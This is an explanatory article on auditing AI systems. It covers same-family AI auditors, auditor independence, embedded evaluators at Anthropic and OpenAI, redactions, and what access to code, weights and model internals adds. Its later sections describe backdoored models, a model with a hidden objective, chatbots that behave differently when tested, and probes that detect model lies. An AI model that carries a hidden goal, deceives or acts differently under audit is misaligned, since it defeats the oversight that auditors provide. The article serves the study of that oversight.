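Companies increasingly use AI to audit AI, but two models from the same family may overlook the same faults. In the Hugging Face investigation, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and some of the agents under investigation were also GPT-5.6 Sol. Ghanem and Al-Bander call the components that a system depends on its "substrate". They grade an audit on its evidence, on who controls the auditor, and on how far the auditor's substrate differs from that of the system being audited. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

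The paper illustrates the danger with an AI agent that matches a company's orders, invoices and receipts. The company's internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. In the paper's model, this audit finds and reports 5.9% of the faults that the first agent missed, counting only the kinds of fault the audit could in principle see.

No one measured this figure. It follows from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose:

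- the first agent misses 10% of faults
- 90% of its misses come from weaknesses that the second agent shares
- the internal team reports 60% of the faults that the second agent finds.

Out of 1,000 faults, the first agent misses 100. The second agent is bound to miss 90 of those too, but it catches nearly all of the other ten, or about 9.9% of the 100. Multiplying by the reporting rate of 0.6 gives 5.9%. If the share of the first agent's misses that the second is bound to repeat varies from 80% to 95%, and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The model leaves out any faults that the human auditors would find on their own.

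In the same model, an internal team can outperform an outside auditor. An outside firm that uses the auditee's own AI model family finds and reports 8.9% of the missed faults in the worst case, while an internal team with a different kind of AI model and attested records does so for 51.6%. These figures also rest on chosen values, and the second falls to 30.6% under a less favourable assumption. But the reasoning behind them is plausible, and New York's law on hiring tools is weak on this point because it requires an independent auditor without considering whether the auditor's software has anything in common with the tool.

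Adding more AI auditors of the same kind doesn't help much. If the errors of any two auditors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* auditors are equivalent to about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.44. Those judges were rating text, not auditing, so the figure for audits may differ.

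### Who sets the questions and pays the bill

The auditee can also get a favourable result without altering any records, by choosing what the auditor examines. The bank could commission an audit of its loan decisions from January to June, when it approved women at 86% of the rate for men. The report would be accurate, but it would leave out the cut-off change in July, which would have lowered the ratio to 77% if applied to the same applications.

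The auditee usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, and an auditee that dislikes a report can look for another firm. This arrangement is grade 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor, above self-review (0) and review by a second team in the same organisation (1). Grade 3 requires that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access.

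Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for audits of frontier developers. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the company, and people moving between auditing and the industry would have a waiting period. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures and change the scope if something unexpected came up. Brundage and colleagues also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the auditee, and a body with government-approved standards that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation.

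Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust, from level 1, where the auditor accepts most of the company's statements, to level 4, where the auditor can rule out significant deception. They recommend level 1, which they described in January 2026 as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Level 2 is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want companies and governments to fund research and early trials to make levels 3 and 4 feasible. That work would presumably include attested hardware and proofs of computation, because an auditor can't rule out deception if the company could have invented its records.

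### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in September both promised "employee-like" or "employee-level" access. More than 100 researchers and others then signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum. The letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of the work. It also calls for frontier developers not to own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment or other reward depend on what they find.

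Anthropic's arrangement with METR started first. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR evaluators company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

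OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Details of their terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

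| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Employee-like | Agreed models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
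| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which is useful but not an audit.

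OpenAI's assessors may see source code if their work needs it, so they could in principle learn more than most of the auditors in earlier examples. But each has a narrow assignment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff, after checking for security problems and conflicts of interest. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short, although he welcomes the programme and calls the assessors credible.

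Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence from the monitoring records before publishing this. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that auditors often find most useful. Apollo can at least tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

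Payment plays a smaller part in these arrangements than in an ordinary audit. METR says it depends on donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs.

### Redactions and the critics' replies

The first large assessment under close access at Anthropic shows how much a company can remove from a report without vetoing it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks from August to October and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

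METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators could share their broadest conclusions freely and had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material. They also published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss. In its earlier pilot with four developers, by contrast, METR reported that it had no further redacted information important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

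The reason Anthropic gave METR was that the information could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of the company's computing power and training. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the material and publish reasoned conclusions instead of the full evidence.

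That is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, especially here, because a report on how Anthropic speeds up its research could easily teach a competitor to do the same. But readers can't judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted material. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same material might have reached a different conclusion.

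An evaluator with access to the private material can still correct a company's public statements. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording was accurate, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much it left out.

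Other critics question the evaluators' independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 members have close ties to the industry through their donors and staff who move between evaluators, charities and AI companies. In a sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce will use AEF-1 to describe its working conditions at OpenAI.

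These are gaps in a standard meant to guarantee independence, and the forum could close several of them by asking for more disclosure. They don't show that any particular evaluation was biased. METR stated that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. An evaluator that only wanted to please the company would not volunteer that, though one example can't settle whether evaluators are independent.

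Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator that takes no money from a company still needs the company's permission to come back, and a harsh report may put that at risk. Disclosure can't solve this problem. The letter's ban on rewards tied to findings could in principle cover an invitation to return, but that would be hard to enforce, because a company that grants access voluntarily can decline to invite evaluators back without giving a reason. Only an outside party with the power to require access, such as a regulator, can remove the incentive to be lenient. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* similarly warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

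A regulator could also check the redactions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that boards, executives and in some cases regulators receive the full report while the public gets a shorter version. Transluce will send its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the same group of organisations, so it is a weaker check than a regulator. An evaluator could publish a hash of its full report when it releases the redacted one. A court or regulator that later obtained the full text could then confirm that nobody had changed it and compare the two versions.

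## What access to code, weights or model internals adds

An auditor with complete and tamper-evident records might still learn more from the source code, the weights or the model's intermediate calculations. Companies usually resist giving this access, and some argue that auditors don't need it. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the statement, call it unsubstantiated. *Joint Letter on AI Proposal*, which the Polish business association ZPP published that October, made the milder objection that the draft's duty to reveal source code to the authorities was disproportionate as worded.

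For Google's position to hold, four things have to be true:

1. A learned system's behaviour comes from its weights and data, so the code reveals little about it.
2. Any harm the system does shows in its outputs.
3. An auditor can sample the outputs well enough to find the harm.
4. The outputs and records that the auditor receives are honest.

### Behaviour in the weights: X's published code

The social network X has twice published the code of its recommendation system, and both releases suggest that outsiders can tell little about a learned system from its code. The 2023 release left out the model's weights, the training data and several key parameters, according to CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. A former executive told Fortune (2023) that showing the algorithm without the data was mostly "smoke and mirrors".

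Outsiders learned something from that release because people at the company had set some of the rules by hand. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), a reply to a post counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counted as much as 75. An auditor could have asked whether those numbers favored posts that started arguments.

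By the second release, in January 2026, X was using a model based on Grok, its chatbot, to make most of these decisions. The new system ranks posts by the model's estimate of how likely a user is to like or share them. In documentation quoted by PPC Land, X says it eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". X also withheld how much each kind of interaction counts, citing security. Outsiders could still learn small facts, such as that the system filters out posts more than a day old. But John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that nobody could use the release for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said he had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

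In May 2026 X (2026) added a pipeline that outsiders can run end to end, so Lazzaroni's complaint applies to the January release. An auditor who uses the pipeline would still have to show that it ranks posts the same way X's servers do.

### Behaviour in the code: New York's DNA software

Many systems that affect people's lives contain rules written by programmers, and for these systems the code matters a great deal. One example is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed in 2010 to analyse DNA samples containing material from several people. The office used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017.

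FST calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample divided by its probability if the suspect did not. It does this at each of 15 loci (places on the genome) and multiplies the results. The office described a ratio of 10 to 100 as "moderate" support for the prosecution's version, and one of 100 to 1,000 as "strong".

*The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the office changed FST after a state commission approved it. The office began using FST in April 2011, took it offline almost immediately, and brought it back in June with a new function. The function dropped a locus from the calculation if the frequencies of the DNA variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. The office did not tell the commission, and FST's results did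 not indicate when it had dropped a locus. An assistant director later stated that the office didn't have to report the change because it had not affected the program's methodology.

Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 500, and the one remaining locus favours the defendant with a ratio of 0.1. The full calculation gives 50, or moderate support. If FST drops the remaining locus, the jury hears 500, or strong support. In other cases the function could drop a locus that pointed to guilt.

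Defence lawyers suspected a problem before they saw the code. Richard Torres, of New York's Legal Aid Society, says state judges would not order the office to share the code, so his colleague Clinton Hughes and student interns built a program to perform the same calculations. On the office's own validation data, their program often agreed with FST but sometimes did not, and the lawyers couldn't tell which program was wrong.

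In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give the code to a defence team under a protective order. The team's expert, Nathan Adams, found that FST did not calculate its results the way the office had described. Caproni unsealed the code in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, as Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports.

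Matthews, Adams, Hughes and colleagues then ran FST with the function on and off. The function dropped at least one locus in 104 of the 439 mixtures in the office's validation study.

| People compared with the samples | Comparisons | Changes in the verbal strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known contributors | 1,245 | 36 (2.9%) |
| Non-contributors, using 40 affected mixtures | 28,000 | 115 (0.4%) |

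Among the non-contributors, the function created four false matches and removed five. The researchers call the number of affected results modest and found no evidence that the office meant to disadvantage defendants. But most comparisons gave results so extreme that dropping a locus could hardly change them. Among known contributors with less extreme likelihood ratios (between 0.001 and 1,000), the verbal description of the evidence's strength changed in 17.5% of cases. A defendant in such a case could not have known that FST had discarded favourable evidence.

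Hughes's program found the discrepancy without the code, which is a fair point in favor of output testing, but it could not identify the cause. There was also no correct answer to check the results against, because even a sample of known composition has no true likelihood ratio. A complete version history would have shown the June 2011 change, if the office had thought it worth recording for outsiders.

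The loan system also combines the vendor's model, whose weights were learned, with software that programmers wrote to turn a blank income field into a number. The vendor could let the auditor read that software while keeping its training program and weights private.

### Harms that don't show in the outputs

Cen and Alur make the most careful case for relying on outputs. They argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access, for several reasons besides secrecy:

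- The results concern the particular model in service.
- The auditor can test situations that haven't happened yet, including before launch.
- The same test works on different kinds of model, and still works after a developer redesigns one.
- Repeated testing is cheap. A comparable test of a company's human recruiters would require gathering them all to judge a stack of invented applications, and they could behave better than usual for the day.

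Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. In an earlier draft, *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, they called black-box access "often sufficient". Their published paper presents it as a minimum that some audits need to go beyond, since auditors can't tell from outputs what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

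Casper and colleagues argue that outputs can also mislead auditors about the system itself. A model can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way that the test doesn't trigger. A language model's explanation of its decision often doesn't match how it reached the decision. An auditor with only black-box access also can't test components separately. If the bank's chatbot refuses to discuss bankruptcy, the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model learned to refuse or a filter is blocking its answers. If a filter is responsible, the chatbot could start discussing bankruptcy once the bank removes it.

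These objections matter little when the claim is about outcomes. The bank's claim that it approved women at no less than 80% of the rate for men is true or false regardless of how the model made its decisions. The objections matter more when a rejected applicant wants to know why, or when the bank has to fix the problem.

Cen and Alur also point out in their draft that the amount of access an auditor can obtain depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the law presumes that the vendor's model is fair until an auditor shows otherwise, the vendor does best by revealing as little as possible. If the law instead presumes that the model is unfair, the vendor has a reason to offer more queries, more data or a look inside the model, because it fails the audit without good evidence.

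### Problems that sampling misses

Any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs to an AI system. Casper and colleagues note that black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. If someone had tampered with the vendor's training data so that the model approved any application from an employer called "Quillfeather Ltd", 30,000 random applications would probably not include that name.

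Deeper access lets an auditor search in a more targeted way. The techniques below come mainly from Casper and colleagues, from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and from Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025).

| Extra access | What it lets the auditor do | Risk to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities behind each answer | Estimate how often a rare answer would occur, with fewer queries | An outsider could work out the model's size and design |
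| Intermediate calculations | Look for internal signs of lying, or remove a concept and see what changes | An outsider could reconstruct parts of the model |
| Gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes | Search directly for inputs that cause failures, and look for backdoors | The same |
| Permission to train the model further | Bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden | Someone could misuse the altered model or leak the method |

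The access in the first row can save an auditor many queries. Suppose the bank's chatbot has a one-in-1,000 chance of beginning its answer with "Yes" when a customer asks whether a loan is risk-free. By the rule of three, an auditor would need about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. An auditor with access to the probabilities could read the figure after a single query.

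Auditors' ability to train the model further matters most if customers, or someone who stole the weights, could do the same. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. A black-box test of the original model would not reveal this vulnerability.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. According to a summary by Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. This is evidence that deeper access helps with such problems, but a contest between a few teams can't separate the effect of access from the teams' skill, or the effect of the weights from that of the data.

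Tlaie and Farrell argue that black-box testing mostly amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is unfair to an audit of the loan model, where the auditor measures the model's scores. It better describes some tests of chatbots, which may behave differently when they detect a test.

### When more queries help more than deeper access

Auditors can lack data and computing power as well as access, though most of the debate is about access alone. Goyal and colleagues varied all three and measured how much each helped. For each combination, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job, then tested it on examples it had not seen.

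| | Fairness gap | Falsified responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's question | How far apart are the average predictions for two groups? | Did the developer report the response to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Systems audited | 1,650 small simulated classifiers | 1,500 small simulated classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per classifier | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
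| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | 1,200 to 30,000 weights |

The probe first received the system's prediction or reply, which was the shallowest level of access. It then received the numerical score or probabilities behind that output, followed by the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations), from the layer nearest the output back towards the input.

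Deeper access hardly improved estimates of the fairness gap, cutting the average error by 1 to 3 percentage points. Going from 4 queries to 100 with a reasonably large probe cut it by 4 to 10 points, and using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10.

Simple statistics explain most of this. A fairness gap is the difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer and the main obstacle is chance. Suppose an auditor sends *n* random applications to a model, half from each group, and the model approves about half of each. The standard error of the estimated gap, which is roughly the size of a typical error, is:

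√(0.25/(*n*/2) + 0.25/(*n*/2)) = 1/√*n*

An estimate of the bank's approval gap is typically off by about ten percentage points with 100 applications, and by about one point with 10,000, the number the bank received in six months. An auditor who wants to know the gap should therefore use any bargaining power to get more decisions rather than access to the weights.

### Fairwashing

Unlimited queries are of little use to an auditor if the answers are false. Fairwashing means presenting an auditor with a misleadingly fair picture of a system. A company might do this by choosing flattering records, offering an innocent explanation for a biased decision, or giving the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can improve a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

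Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and fully controlled the exhaust only during them. Researchers from West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road, without the source code. Black-box results are guaranteed to match how an AI system behaves in practice only if the system treats the auditor like everybody else, though Cen and Alur claim the guarantee without this condition. The bank's auditor could check for different treatment by sending test applications through the ordinary website and comparing the scores with those the vendor supplies for the audit.

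In their second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who sometimes reported a classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They measured the probe's success by its AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the probability that a falsified response gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

A probe given only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50, however much data or computing power it had, because either answer looks plausible to someone who doesn't know the model. On average, adding the numerical score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even with every layer the typical probe ranked a falsified response below an honest one in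 nearly a third of pairs.

Access to model internals helped because the early layers retain traces of the input, and a false answer is harder to disguise when the auditor can see the steps that led to it. More data helped up to about 100 queries per classifier, but using a larger probe rarely did.

Attested hardware or a zero-knowledge proof could also rule out this kind of substitution without revealing any of the model's hidden layers.

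### Detecting lies

For the third experiment, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts from models by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the system's instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

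| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Without hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| With the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

These are average AUROCs. The probe scored slightly higher with 100 transcripts and that one layer than with 3,000 transcripts without it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer that showed the auditor only one layer would have provided most of the benefit. Results varied by model, however. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model using only the text of the reply, and for Mistral many transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

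A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. One with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, then among 100,000 replies it would catch 90 of the 100 lies and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be correct.

The detectors also did poorly on lies unlike those in their training. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds. In one new setting, where models under pressure from a harmful request gave a different answer from their usual one, the detectors for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Adding transcripts usually made probes with hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lie.

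This is probably because the detectors partly learned to recognise when a model has been told to lie. On Meta's model, performance fell least in a game whose instructions can also tell the model to lie. An auditor of the bank's chatbot would worry more about it misleading customers without being told to, and should test a detector on such lies before trusting it.

### Whether one kind of access can replace another

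Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power are partly interchangeable, so an auditor who can't see a model's internals might negotiate for more queries instead. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, however, argues that different aspects of access don't appear to substitute for one another. Its example is a backdoor, which is very hard to find by querying a model, even with all the training data.

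The two positions concern different problems, so they conflict less than they seem to. More queries can replace access to internals when the auditor is estimating an average, such as an approval gap, but not when the fault appears only on an input nobody would think to try, or when a yes-or-no answer gives no sign of where it came from.

The experiments are also a limited guide to real audits. The simulated classifiers took only five inputs and had three small hidden layers, so a layer that revealed falsified responses there might reveal much less in a large model. The researchers could train their probes on more than 1,000 similar classifiers whose true fairness gaps or falsified responses they knew, whereas a real auditor usually has one system and doesn't know these things about it. Some of the published results are the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate how well a probe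 typically performs. Goyal and colleagues did not test the value of the weights, training data or source code, so their finding that access has diminishing returns applies only to hidden layers.

Giving deeper access may be getting easier. In March 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible, and by the autumn of 2026 outside evaluators had desks at Anthropic. A small vendor of credit models may not have the staff to host evaluators, but it could more easily take an afternoon to show the bank's auditor how its program handles a blank field.
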